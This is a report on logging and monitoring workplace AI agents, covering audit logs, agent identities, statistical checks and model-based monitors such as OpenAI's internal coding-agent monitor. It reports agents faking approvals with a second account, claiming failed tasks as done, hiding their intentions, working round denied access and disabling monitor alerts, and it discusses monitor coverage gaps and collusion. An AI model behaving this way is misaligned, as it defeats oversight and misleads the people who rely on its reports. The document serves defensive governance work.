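There is some direct evidence that workers hide their AI use. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), an interview study of blind and low-vision software professionals, found that three participants used generative AI on a personal laptop while keeping it off company devices. They may have had more to lose from a ban than most staff, as some feared being slower at work without AI. *Configuration Work* (2025) found that many workers hide or play down their AI use when asked, especially where guidelines discourage it.

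The best measured case is Italy's national ban on ChatGPT, which the country's data protection authority imposed on 1 April 2023. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared software developers there with developers in Austria and France. Among Italian developers who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing new software on a given day fell by about half over the first two business days, then recovered. Searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, rose across Italy, as did use of the anonymity network Tor. Developers may have recovered so quickly because they got round the ban, or because they managed without ChatGPT. *Beyond Code* (2025) found an immediate 8.7 percent drop in Italian developers' productivity, and notes that the true effect could be larger because some people kept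 using ChatGPT. These figures don't transfer directly to a workplace, because an employer has other powers, such as dismissal.

Bello and Hastings (2026) model bans in *Governing Bring Your Own AI* and conclude that prohibition leaves risk close to where it started. In their model, the gap in protection shrinks in proportion to the share of seven technical controls a company has in place, such as software that blocks uploads of confidential files. They define prohibition as a policy with none of these controls, and their conclusion follows from that definition, so it is an argument against unenforced bans but provides no evidence about companies that also block AI sites.

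Measuring AI use on personal devices before and after a company ban would settle the matter, but companies can't easily do that. Until someone does, a narrow ban seems safer than a general one. For instance, a company could forbid putting customer records into unapproved tools and offer an approved tool for the same work. Gartner's 88 percent suggests that the approved tool won't end personal use, but it should bring some of the work back to where IT can see it.

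When the detector in *Detecting Shadow AI* finds an unapproved agent, it shows the user the policy and the approved alternatives in a notice that the user must acknowledge. It does not block the agent. Its developers argue that most people who run unapproved agents do so in good faith and may not know that a policy exists. They have not yet tested the notice on a real workforce.

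## Recording what staff and agents do

The inventory lists the purchasing agent and what it is allowed to do, but finding out what it did on 2 April requires a record of that day's sessions.

For staff who only use a chatbot, a short record is usually enough: who used which tool, when, and whether they uploaded a file. If they then change something in the company's systems, those systems already log it. An agent makes the changes itself, so the record of its work needs to be much fuller.

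### One purchase request, step by step

In the invented company, the first of the supplier's €4,000 requests arrives on the morning of 2 April. Suppose the purchasing rules require two quotes for anything over €2,500. The request has only one, so it needs an exception. A useful record of the session might contain:

| Time | Event | What the record holds |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Task received | Request 4417 for €4,000, sent by supplier 208 through the supplier portal; session number; agent name; version of its instructions; model and pinned version |
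| 10:02:14 | Tool call: read purchasing rules | Input: furniture, €4,000. Result: two quotes needed |
| 10:02:19 | Tool call: read supplier record | Input: supplier 208. Result: approved supplier, one quote on file |
| 10:02:26 | Model's written reasoning | One quote is missing, but the amount is under €5,000, so an exception is allowed |
| 10:02:27 | Approval | No person asked; €5,000 limit set by the head of purchasing in March |
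| 10:02:28 | Tool call: approve request | Input: request 4417, reason "single quote". Result: accepted, order 9031 |

Nothing in this session looks wrong, and the sessions for the other two requests would look the same. The weekly check catches the split order only because the supplier number and the amount have their own fields, so a program can add up the amounts for each supplier. If they appeared only in the model's sentences, somebody would have to read each session.

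The log needs an approval row even when nobody approved anything, because without it an auditor couldn't tell a session that needed no approval from one where somebody skipped a required approval. The log also needs tool results, because the purchasing system may refuse an agent's attempt to approve an order.

The reasoning a model writes on the way to an answer is the weakest part of the record. It may not match what led to the model's choice, and customers may not get all of it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's document of that name, explains that Anthropic summarises its models' reasoning by default. In its Fable 5 model, a smaller model also paraphrases some of the text between tool calls. This makes it harder for competitors to train their own models on the output. The reasoning can help a customer decide where to look, but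 the tool calls and their results are better evidence of what happened.

### Why each agent needs its own identity

If four agents log in to the purchasing system as "automation", the system records them as one user. IT can't tell which of them approved an order, and can't disable one without stopping the other three. It is worse if an agent uses an employee's login, because the system then records that the employee approved the order. So each agent should have its own account, with a named owner, credentials that expire, and only the rights its task needs.

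Agents also pass work to each other, which makes it harder to tell who authorised what. A person may ask one agent to plan a task, and that agent may give part of it to a second agent, which then calls a tool. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues that existing access systems typically record only the most recent caller. That loses the information needed to judge whether the whole chain had authority to act.

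Tallam's design records every link and gives the last agent only the powers that all the links share. For example, if a trainee who may approve orders up to €500 asks the purchasing agent to approve one, the agent's limit for that task drops from €5,000 to €500. This rule held in every test of the core software, but Tallam has not yet tested the full system with live agents.

Without such a rule, an agent can get results it had no right to produce itself by asking another agent with wider access. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026) describes this, citing a report by the security company Arrakis, which examined thousands of agents in its customers' systems over 12 weeks. About 76 percent of the enabled agents had not run in 60 days but still had their credentials and connections. Nineteen percent used non-expiring keys or tokens written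 into their settings. Some of the idle agents probably run once a quarter, and Arrakis's customers may not be typical. But if each agent has its own account, IT can at least see when the agent was last active and ask its owner whether to close the account.

The people who approve an agent's actions need verified identities as well. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent with internet access proposed a code change to an open-source project, then used a second account it controlled to make the change look approved. A name in an approval field is weak evidence of approval unless the approver signed in through a system where the agent can't create accounts.

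How to identify agents is one of the less settled questions in this subject. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a companion to the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, include traceable identity and auditability among ten principles for managing agents, and note that practice is much more mature for some principles than for others. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists identity standards for agents among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies still have to fill. Inside one company, the ordinary account system is mostly enough. The gap is more serious when a supplier's agent negotiates with the company's agent and neither company can check whom the other agent represents.

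### Common formats

A company that buys agents from several suppliers gets logs in several formats. The main attempt at a common format is OpenTelemetry, an open standard that many companies already use to record what their ordinary software does. It describes one run as a trace made up of spans. Each span covers one piece of work and records its start time, its end time and a link to the span that started it. The purchasing session would be one trace, with a span for each tool call. OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI add standard names for the agent, the model, the tool and the number of tokens (fragments of text) the model processed.

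In early 2026, OpenTelemetry still labelled these conventions as in development, so names can change between versions. By default, they leave out the text of prompts and tool results because it may be sensitive. A team that accepts the defaults would learn that the agent called the "approve request" tool, but not which request it approved or for how much. The team also has to add its own fields for human approvals and the spending limit in force.

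*Traccia* (Naik, Saroj and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial product that builds on OpenTelemetry, adding policy checks and fingerprints that reveal alterations. Naik and colleagues sell the product, but they seem right that general monitoring tools record how software ran and can't show whether a jump in activity is normal work or an attack.

### Turning a log into evidence

Developers keep a debugging log to find faults, and they may record only a sample of sessions, change the format whenever they like and delete everything after two weeks. Audit evidence has to convince someone who wasn't there and who may distrust the people who kept the records, so it must be complete, show whether anyone has altered it, and still be readable years later. Mondaq's *Three Disclosures, Three Different Unintended Failures (OpenAI, Anthropic, And Now AISI)*, a legal commentary on agent incidents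 in the summer of 2026, expects the legal questions to depend on how organisations establish authority, attribution, accountability and evidence. A debugging log helps little with any of these if an administrator could have edited it.

Companies can easily forget that records must still be readable when they are audited. By the January audit, the supplier may have withdrawn the model, in which case nobody could rerun the session. The spending limit may have changed again, and the one developer who knew what the field "exc_2" meant may have left. The company should store the agent's instructions, the rules in force and a description of each field with the sessions, in a plain text format. It shouldn't rely on the supplier's copy, because *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, and a yearly audit would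 usually come after that.

To make alterations visible, software can chain the entries together with a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing the text changes the fingerprint. In a chain, the software computes each fingerprint from the new entry and the fingerprint before it:

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

A toy version shows how this works. Take the previous fingerprint (0 at the start), multiply it by 31, add the amount of the order, and keep the remainder after dividing by 997. Suppose somebody later changes the second order from €4,000 to €400 and recomputes everything after it:

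| Entry | Original amount | Original fingerprint | Altered amount | New fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €4,000 | 12 | €4,000 | 12 |
| 2 | €4,000 | 384 | €400 | 772 |
| 3 | €4,000 | 949 | €4,000 | 16 |

The altered log is consistent with itself, but its last fingerprint is now 16, so anyone who wrote down 949 on the day will know that something has changed. An administrator who holds both the log and the only copy of the fingerprints can rewrite the whole chain. The company therefore has to send the latest fingerprint and the number of entries to somebody outside IT every day.

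The toy function is too weak for real use because it gives, for example, orders of €3,003 and €4,000 the same fingerprint. Real systems usually use SHA-256, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible fingerprints, and nobody has published a way to find two texts that share one. But even a perfect chain can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software recorded everything the agent did.

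### Testing whether the record is complete

The best way to test whether an agent's log is complete is to start from the systems the agent changed. For example, the purchasing system keeps its own list of approved orders, and each order approved by the agent's account should match a tool call in the agent's log. If the purchasing system lists 412 approvals by the agent in April, and the log contains 405 approval calls, of which 398 match a listed approval, then the log covers 398 / 412, or about 97 percent, of the approvals.

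The seven calls with no matching approval are probably attempts that the purchasing system refused. The 14 approvals with no matching call are more worrying. The logging software may have crashed, or somebody may be running a second, unlogged copy of the agent. Either way, IT has 14 order numbers to follow up. The same method works for emails, using the mail server, and for payments, using the bank statement. The method depends on the agent having its own account, because otherwise its approvals are mixed up with those of staff.

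In its research on how people use Claude Code, Anthropic had a model label session transcripts and checked the labels against separately recorded data. More than 90 percent of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code showed code changes in that data. This is a good check on the labels, but it can't find sessions without transcripts, because it starts from the transcripts.

A session in which an agent only reads may leave no trace in the systems it visits. The company can check for unrecorded activity by comparing its logs with the supplier's bill. If the supplier charges for 50 million tokens and the logs account for 41 million, about 18 percent of the agents' activity is missing from the logs.

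### Agents that nobody was recording

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes a case in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Anthropic was not logging this employee's AI use, and its automated monitoring did not cover it. The agent started further agents, also unmonitored, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. People noticed the missing jobs, which led them to the agents.

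Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake. This may well be right, but Anthropic can't confirm it because nothing recorded what the agent was doing. The case came to light only because jobs went missing, which wouldn't have happened if the agent had only read sensitive files. Comparing the computers' records of who started and deleted jobs with the agent logs might have exposed the gap in logging earlier, provided that the agents had their own accounts.

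The gap was still partly open when the report came out. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes Anthropic's admission in the report that monitoring doesn't cover all employees or all use on the most sensitive computers. At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced that the company had extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents built on its most advanced models. The company was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, an independent evaluator, assesses the part of the report that covers monitoring. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively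 lightweight, so it doesn't test how well the monitoring works in practice.

A second failure in the same report turned out better because the raw records survived. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité de ses IA* (2026) describes how one technical setting switched off both the filters meant to block exchanges about biological weapons and the logging of the filters' alerts. This lasted eleven months and affected about 50,000 outside contractors and 133 million exchanges.

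Anthropic still had the exchanges, so it ran a model over them afterwards. The model flagged 1,197, and all but 62 of these came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate tests. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The unmonitored agents left nothing to review in this way, so it helps to store sessions separately from the alerts they produce. It also helps to count the alerts, since a filter that handles millions of exchanges and never logs an alert is probably broken.

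### Storage and secrets

Session records can grow quickly because many agents send the whole conversation back to the model at every step. If each step adds 10 KB and the log stores every request in full, a 50-step session takes up 10 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 12,750 KB, although it contains only 500 KB of new text. For 100,000 such sessions a month, that is about 1.3 TB instead of 50 GB. Storing each piece of text once and pointing to it afterwards avoids most of this duplication.

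Keeping only a sample of sessions is cheaper still, but it makes poor evidence. If the company keeps one session in ten at random, the chance that it has all three of the supplier's split orders is one in a thousand. A better way to save money is to keep the tool calls from every session for a long time and the full text for a shorter time.

Full records also collect things nobody meant to store, such as passwords, access keys and customers' personal details. An attacker who gets into the log may find more there than in any single system the agents use. The logging software should remove known kinds of secrets before writing an entry, and only a few people should be able to read the log.

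The company may later have to delete personal data from the log, but deleting an entry breaks the hash chain. One solution is to keep the sensitive text in a separate store and put only its fingerprint in the chain, so that the company can delete the text and leave the chain intact. The software should mix a random value into each fingerprint and delete that value along with the text. Otherwise, somebody could work out a short text, such as a name, by testing guesses against the fingerprint.

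### Employees' privacy

Records of an agent's session often contain personal data about the employee who started it. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an employer needs a legal basis for collecting this data, has to tell staff about it, and may collect only what the purpose requires. Consent is rarely a valid basis because employees can't easily refuse their employer, so companies usually rely on a legitimate interest such as security and have to show that the monitoring is necessary and proportionate. Recording every order an agent approves should be easy to justify, but storing everything staff type into a chatbot is much harder to justify because people ask chatbots about their health and their managers.

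The leading European case is *Bărbulescu v. Romania*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2017. A company had recorded an engineer's private messages on an account he had opened for work, and dismissed him for personal use. The court found that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his privacy. It told courts to consider, among other things, whether the employer had given advance notice, how far the monitoring went, and whether something less intrusive would have worked.

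Some countries also give staff representatives a say in monitoring. In Germany, a works council has a right of co-determination over technical systems that monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The courts apply this to systems that are merely capable of such monitoring, which includes most agent logs, so a company there will likely have to negotiate before it switches logging on. The negotiations will probably be easier if the company records agents' actions in full but keeps only basic usage data on staff chats, and requires a stated reason and a second person's agreement to open the text of a chat.

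### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires logs only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26(6) require the system's supplier and the organisation that uses it to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

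These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law known as the digital omnibus. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, which include hiring and credit. For AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as toys, they apply from 2 August 2028.

The invented company's purchasing agent is probably not high-risk. But a tool that scored staff by reading their agent sessions could well be high-risk, because the Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that monitor and evaluate employees' performance and behaviour. Employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

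Six months is too short a retention period for a yearly audit. The company would delete the session of 2 April in early October, before the auditors come in January. But data protection law doesn't allow the company to keep it indefinitely just in case. The company could set a fixed period that lasts until the auditors have finished with that year, perhaps 15 to 18 months, and write down the reason.

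## Turning records into alerts

The log of 2 April contains everything needed to spot the split order, but only if someone looks at it. At 100,000 agent sessions a month, the invented company's staff can read only a tiny share, so automated checks have to pick out the sessions worth reading. Fixed rules compare a record with a limit, statistical checks look for changes in how often something happens, and model-based monitors evaluate whole sessions. These methods fail in different cases, so a company whose agents handle money will probably want all three.

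### Fixed rules

A fixed rule checks a few log fields and returns yes or no. For example, a rule might raise an alert when an agent approves a payment above €5,000, or when an agent sends data to an address that no agent has used in the past 90 days. Rules take very little computing power, and an auditor can read them and rerun them on old records. They need fields that are recorded reliably, and the address rule also needs some history, because without it every address would appear new.

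A limit on single payments would have missed the split order. The weekly check catches it because its rule covers a sequence of actions, raising an alert when an agent's approvals for one supplier pass €5,000 in seven days. If the company ran the check after every approval, the alert would come a week earlier, on 2 April, when the second order brought the total to €8,000 and the third had not yet gone through. The same rule would flag a stationery firm that receives six ordinary orders of €900 in a week. Counting only exceptions to the purchasing rules would remove most of those false alerts.

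Most existing safeguards examine one step at a time. As Kaptein and colleagues explain, access control can stop an agent from sending email at all, but it doesn't account for the agent's earlier actions. A content filter can find a social security number in an email, but it can't detect that the agent read confidential deal data just before writing it. A sequence rule can detect this if the software marks the session when the agent opens restricted data, then raises an alert at any later message to an outside address.

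Kaptein and colleagues describe such a policy as a function with four inputs: the agent's identity, the steps so far, the proposed next step, and the state of the organisation. The function returns the probability of a violation, which is always 0 or 1 for a simple yes-or-no rule. Their paper presents a framework without experiments, but the inputs show which records a sequence rule needs.

Those records may have to come from several agents. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of a financial firm with an information barrier between its advisory agent and its trading agent. The advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then hands a task to the trading agent. Each agent stays within its own permissions, so a rule that checks one log at a time doesn't detect a problem. To catch this, the firm has to link the two sessions, which is another use for a record of which agent called which.

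Rules miss whatever their writers didn't foresee, and rules written too broadly bury the real cases in false alarms. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested for both problems using coding-agent sessions that AI models wrote from 127 patterns of real incidents, such as leaked passwords and deleted databases. Each bad session had a harmless counterpart with the same task. One detector, which used 847 text patterns from public security rule sets, flagged 86 percent of 108 bad sessions and 78 percent of 108 harmless ones, all of them new to it.

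Even its correct alerts came, on average, five steps before the agent did anything wrong, which means the patterns had matched harmless code. A narrower detector, with 23 categories of forbidden behaviour, flagged 25 percent of the harmless sessions but only 24 percent of the bad ones. It missed every case in which an agent gave itself extra rights.

These results are a reason not to buy a generic set of patterns and switch them all on. They apply less to a rule based on a company's own written limit, because such a rule checks for the breach itself, while a text pattern checks for something that often accompanies a breach but also often appears without one.

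### Changes in rates

A statistical check tracks counts over time, such as errors per week, approvals per day or refused requests per hour, and raises an alarm when the rate seems to have changed. It suits problems that no single session reveals, such as an agent that gets slightly worse after its supplier changes the model.

Suppose the company's staff check a sample of 500 agent outputs each week. Normally 2 percent are wrong, or about 10 a week. If the error rate rises to 3 percent, the count rises to about 15. Chance alone moves the weekly count by three or four in either direction, so a week with 14 errors could easily be normal.

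The obvious check is an alarm that goes off when a week's count reaches 20 errors. About 3 in 1,000 normal weeks set it off, so the company gets a false alarm roughly every six years. But at the new error rate, only about 12 in 100 weeks set it off, so the company takes about eight weeks on average to learn of the problem.

A running total does better because it remembers earlier weeks. The method is called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. Each week, the company takes the number of errors, subtracts 12.5, and adds the result to the total. If the total falls below zero, it goes back to zero:

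*S*ₙ = max(0, *S*ₙ₋₁ + *x*ₙ − 12.5)

Here *x*ₙ is the number of errors in week *n*, and the alarm goes off when *S*ₙ passes 9.4. In the invented run below, the error rate rises at the start of week 4.

| Week | Errors in 500 | Errors minus 12.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −3.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 13 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 8 | −4.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 14 | +1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 17 | +4.5 | 6.0 |
| 6 | 12 | −0.5 | 5.5 |
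| 7 | 16 | +3.5 | 9.0 |
| 8 | 15 | +2.5 | 11.5 (alarm) |

No week came near 20 errors, but the running total passed 9.4 in the fifth week after the change, which is about how long it takes on average to detect a change of this size. That is three weeks earlier than with the weekly limit, and both methods give a false alarm only about once in six years. With about 23,000 sessions a week and one output from each, an extra 1 percent is 230 wrong outputs a week, or nearly 700 over three weeks.

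The table also suggests that the trouble began around week 4, since the total was last at zero in week 3. IT should look for anything that changed around then, such as a new model version or new instructions.

The figure 12.5 is halfway between the 10 errors of a normal week and the 15 of a bad one. *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university lecture slides by Bourazas (2026), gives the general rule that the amount subtracted is the normal level plus half the change you want to catch. Among all such charts with the same rate of false alarms, the one that uses the halfway value detects that change fastest. A smaller value is better for detecting smaller changes but slower to detect large ones. The alarm level of 9.4 is three times the normal week-to-week variation, which is √(500 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 3.1 errors. Raising the alarm level makes false alarms rarer but delays real ones.

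SAS's *XCHART Statement*, the manual for a statistics package, explains that each point on a CUSUM chart uses every sample so far, while each point on the ordinary chart uses one. JMP's *CUSUM Control Charts* recommends the method for small shifts and gradual drift. Factories have used it for decades, and its international standard covers counts as well as measurements, according to iTeh Standards' *Control charts*. A company can therefore adopt an existing method and needs only a spreadsheet to apply it.

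Finding the errors takes the most work. If a person needs two minutes to check each output, checking 500 a week takes almost 17 hours. The company can run the same calculation on numbers its systems already produce, such as the share of the agent's orders that staff later cancel. These numbers measure errors less directly and can change for other reasons. If cancellations rise every December, for instance, the chart would raise a false alarm unless the company used a different normal level for that month.

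A statistical check is also likely to miss rare failures. If 10 of the month's 100,000 sessions go badly wrong, a sample of 500 has about a 5 percent chance of including any of them. And an alarm shows that the error rate has gone up, but not which sessions to look at.

### Models that read whole sessions

A model-based monitor takes the record of a session, along with the agent's instructions and a description of what counts as a violation. It returns a verdict, usually with a category, a severity and a short explanation. The main advantage of this approach over rules is that nobody has to foresee the exact form of the failure.

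In Felicia and colleagues' test, a small commercial model, GPT-4.1-mini, read each step before the agent carried it out. It flagged 95 percent of the bad sessions and 5.6 percent of the harmless ones. In 89 percent of the bad sessions it caught, the alert came within three steps of the agent's first wrong action, compared with 23 percent for the 847 patterns. The model was slower to catch data leaks and agents that widened their own access, because both often look like normal work at first. AI models wrote the test sessions, which are tidier than real logs, so a monitor on live traffic would probably do worse.

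Model-based monitors did much worse when the evidence of failure was outside the session. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied agents that report a task as done when it isn't. In one example, an airline agent tells a customer that a $686 refund has gone to their card, but the database has no record of it. Advani collected 9,876 simulated customer-service sessions, and a program had checked the state of the database at the end of each one. The agents failed in 1,730 sessions. In the airline and retail tasks, they claimed success in almost half of their failures.

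Five AI models then judged a sample of these sessions under several sets of instructions. Advani scored them by how often a judge rated a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. No combination of model and instructions scored above 0.65, even when the judge had the full task specification. The judges took confident closing words as evidence that the work was done. In a different set of tasks, where the agents wrote no closing message, the judges seemed to treat a longer list of actions as a sign of success, and the best score was 0.54.

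A much simpler program, which weighs the words and word pairs in a session, scored 0.83 on tasks it had not trained on. With the same number of sessions sent for human review, it found four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge. It needs examples with known outcomes from the same kind of work, which many companies don't have. The judges were also older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer ones may catch more false successes. But even a stronger model can't tell from the transcript alone whether an order exists in the purchasing system.

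A company should check such claims against its systems, much as it would when testing whether a log is complete. If the agent says it cancelled order 9031, a script can look up order 9031. Advani found some support for this in a third set of tasks, for a telecom company, where the simulated customer could check the result. Only 3 percent of failures in that set were false successes, although Advani cautions that one such setting can't prove the checking was the cause.

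Model-based monitors have two other weaknesses. A supplier's email in the session could carry a prompt injection aimed at the monitor as well as the agent. The monitor can also change when its vendor updates the model, so it needs the same version pinning and retesting as the agents it checks.

A 50-step session with 500 KB of text is about 125,000 tokens, so 100,000 such sessions a month total 12.5 billion tokens. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, reading them all once would cost $12,500 a month. That is a good reason to send only some sessions to an expensive model, provided that the cheaper check that selects them doesn't drop sessions that need review.

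### How many alerts people can read

Suppose 10 of the month's 100,000 sessions are real failures and the monitor has a recall of 90 percent. It flags 9 of them. With a false positive rate of 0.5 percent, it also flags about 500 of the 99,990 harmless sessions, so 9 of its 509 alerts are real and its precision is under 2 percent. Precision depends on three numbers:

precision = (recall × share of failures) / (recall × share of failures + false positive rate × share of harmless sessions)

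Every row of the table uses 90 percent recall and an assumed 15 minutes for a person to handle each alert. The top row uses the 5.6 percent false positive rate from Felicia and colleagues' test.

| False positive rate | Real alerts | False alerts | Precision | Review time per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6% | 9 | about 5,600 | 0.2% | about 1,400 hours |
| 0.5% | 9 | about 500 | 1.8% | about 127 hours |
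| 0.01% | 9 | about 10 | 47% | about 5 hours |

At a false-alarm rate of 5.6 percent, the company would need about nine full-time reviewers to find nine failures. At 0.5 percent, one reviewer could do the work in most of a month, but would close about 56 false alerts for each real one. People who do that all day start closing alerts by habit. If the reviewer wrongly closes a third of the real alerts, the company catches six failures instead of nine, and effective recall falls from 90 percent to 60 percent. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of model-based monitors, also warns that too many false alarms can overwhelm the people who oversee the system.

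A monitor with perfect recall would catch only one more failure a month and leave the 500 false alerts as they are. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01 percent would save more than 120 hours. As a rough guide, about half of the alerts are real when the false positive rate equals the share of sessions that fail, which is 1 in 10,000 for this company.

Ignoring how rare failures are is called the base-rate fallacy, and published tests of monitors can encourage it. Felicia and colleagues estimate that 60 percent of their model's alerts would be correct in realistic use, but they assume that about 8 percent of sessions go wrong. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict misbehaviour before it happens, also uses 8 percent. It calls a monitor informative if the monitor catches at least three quarters of the bad cases and at least 70 percent of its alerts are correct. A monitor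 that just met both conditions would have a false positive rate of about 2.8 percent. In the invented company, it would raise about 2,800 false alerts a month and find 7 or 8 real failures.

Eight percent may be about right for an agent that is under attack or untested, but it seems far too high for an approved agent doing routine work. A company comparing products should therefore ask for the false positive rate on ordinary sessions and work out the precision from its own numbers.

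A company can also run a second, slower check on alerts before a person sees them. Suppose this check goes through the 509 alerts, keeps 90 percent of the real ones and dismisses 98 percent of the false ones. About 8 real and 10 false alerts then reach a person, who needs less than five hours a month to review them. Recall drops from 90 to 81 percent, so the company misses about one more failure a month. This works only if the second check uses different evidence, such as the purchasing system's own records, because a second model reading the same text may well make the same mistakes.

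A crude first check should decide which sessions get a closer look, but it shouldn't send alerts to people by itself. Felicia and colleagues built a two-stage detector that used the 847 patterns to settle clear cases and sent only doubtful ones to the model. It flagged 44 percent of harmless sessions and caught 76 percent of bad ones, both worse than the model alone.

### OpenAI's monitor of its own coding agents

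The best-documented model-based monitor in daily use belongs to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. OpenAI's earlier *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) explained the basic method, in which one model reads another's written reasoning. It found that models often wrote openly that they meant to cheat on a task. Penalising such statements in training didn't stop most of the cheating and led models to hide their intentions. OpenAI therefore advised developers not to put strong training pressure on the reasoning, so that monitors can still use it.

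In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor for the coding agents its own staff use. According to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026), the monitor is GPT-5.4 Thinking, which reads the full conversation after each session ends, including the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and their results. Within 30 minutes it assigns a category and a severity, and suspicious cases go to people. Less than 0.1 percent of the traffic was outside its coverage, mostly in unusual local set-ups.

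By then the monitor had run for five months and covered tens of millions of sessions. No real session triggered the highest severity, which OpenAI reserves for cases such as coherent scheming against the company. About 1,000 sessions triggered a moderate alert, many of them from staff deliberately testing the system. That is at most one per 10,000 sessions, or six or seven a day, which a small team can read. Tarre gives no count for lower severities.

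The alerts led to some fixes. In one case, an agent that was denied access tried several ways around the restriction before switching to a permitted method. OpenAI traced this partly to the wording of the agent's standing instructions and changed the instructions. Similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop.

OpenAI also compared the monitor's flags with employees' internal reports. The monitor had flagged every session that employees reported, as well as others that nobody had reported. This is good evidence that it catches what people notice, but it doesn't establish its recall. Tarre doesn't give the number of reports, and if there were only 20, a monitor with a recall of 86 percent would have about a 5 percent chance of catching them all. Employees also tend to report conspicuous failures, which are probably the easiest for the monitor to catch, so the comparison may overstate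 its recall.

When an OpenAI employee who worked on the monitor presented it online, a reader made a similar objection, arguing that staff reports are a low bar and that the real test is an attack designed to get past the monitor. The employee replied that an agent would first have to think of such an attack, and that current models reveal enough in their reasoning for the monitor to detect them planning it. The employee also said that testing the monitor with deliberate attacks was a high priority. OpenAI said it could not yet confidently measure how many failures the monitor misses in real traffic. The monitor scored perfectly on a separate test in which an agent tries to sabotage code, but OpenAI said this test was easier than real use in several respects.

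The reply about reasoning looks weaker now than in March. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language report on an October 2026 update, says that OpenAI's newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, have gained more control over what their reasoning reveals. *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) reported the same month that OpenAI's agents had weakened an internal monitoring system and switched off some of its alerts during two coding tasks.

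Another reader asked why anyone should trust a model to report on copies of itself, since a scheming model might cover for them. The employee agreed this was a concern and said the company has to watch for collusion and measure it. But most of the misbehaviour they saw came from models trying too hard to finish the task, or to appear to have finished it, and the strongest model seemed the best judge of that. OpenAI also runs several monitors on each session, some based on older models.

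Some later evidence supports using a strong model as the monitor. Diario TI reports that monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those built on two sibling models. OpenAI concedes that part of the lead came from instructions it had tuned for Sol, and it published no detection rates. This evidence doesn't address the worry about collusion, which only deliberate tests could settle. An ordinary company can reduce the risk cheaply by choosing a monitor from a different supplier than its agents and by keeping a few fixed rules that no model can override.

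The coverage figure has also come into question. In the summer of 2026, the independent evaluator METR and the research group Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the monitoring. Diario TI reports that they found about 10 percent of the coding traffic that should have been monitored may have gone unreviewed between May and July, because some parts of long sessions didn't trigger a review. They also estimated that only 75 to 94 percent of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring at all, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. These figures cover a later period and different traffic from March's 99.9 percent figure, so they don't show that the earlier figure was wrong. OpenAI says it has since fixed most of the weaknesses, but METR has not checked the fixes. The people who run a monitor may not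 know which sessions never reach it, so the completeness tests used for logs are worth running on monitors too.

OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring to more of its work and arranged the checks in layers. The first layer is a set of classifiers that take little compute and look for warning patterns in a model's internal activity. OpenAI sets them to err toward flagging too much, and also passes on a random 5 percent of what they don't flag, in case they miss something new. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains that the internal coding traffic skips this layer and goes straight to a model that reads the session, and another agent then investigates anything suspicious.

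Reviewing a random 5 percent of unflagged sessions would do little for the invented company. Its monitor leaves about 99,500 sessions unflagged, one of which is a real failure. The sample would contain nearly 5,000 sessions but have only a 5 percent chance of including that failure. It would reveal a common kind of failure that the monitor always misses, but the company would learn more about rare kinds from planted failures.

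According to Diario TI, false alarms prevent OpenAI from sending urgent alerts around the clock for all of its work. Only the training of its most advanced models can trigger them at night. Most other traffic triggers them only during working hours, and they are switched off for internal coding agents.

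## Which failures monitoring catches and which it misses

A monitor can flag only failures that leave a trace in the records it reads. A command that deletes a database leaves an obvious trace, but a wrong answer in fluent prose looks the same in the log as a right one. The table sorts common failures by how much of the record someone must read to detect them.

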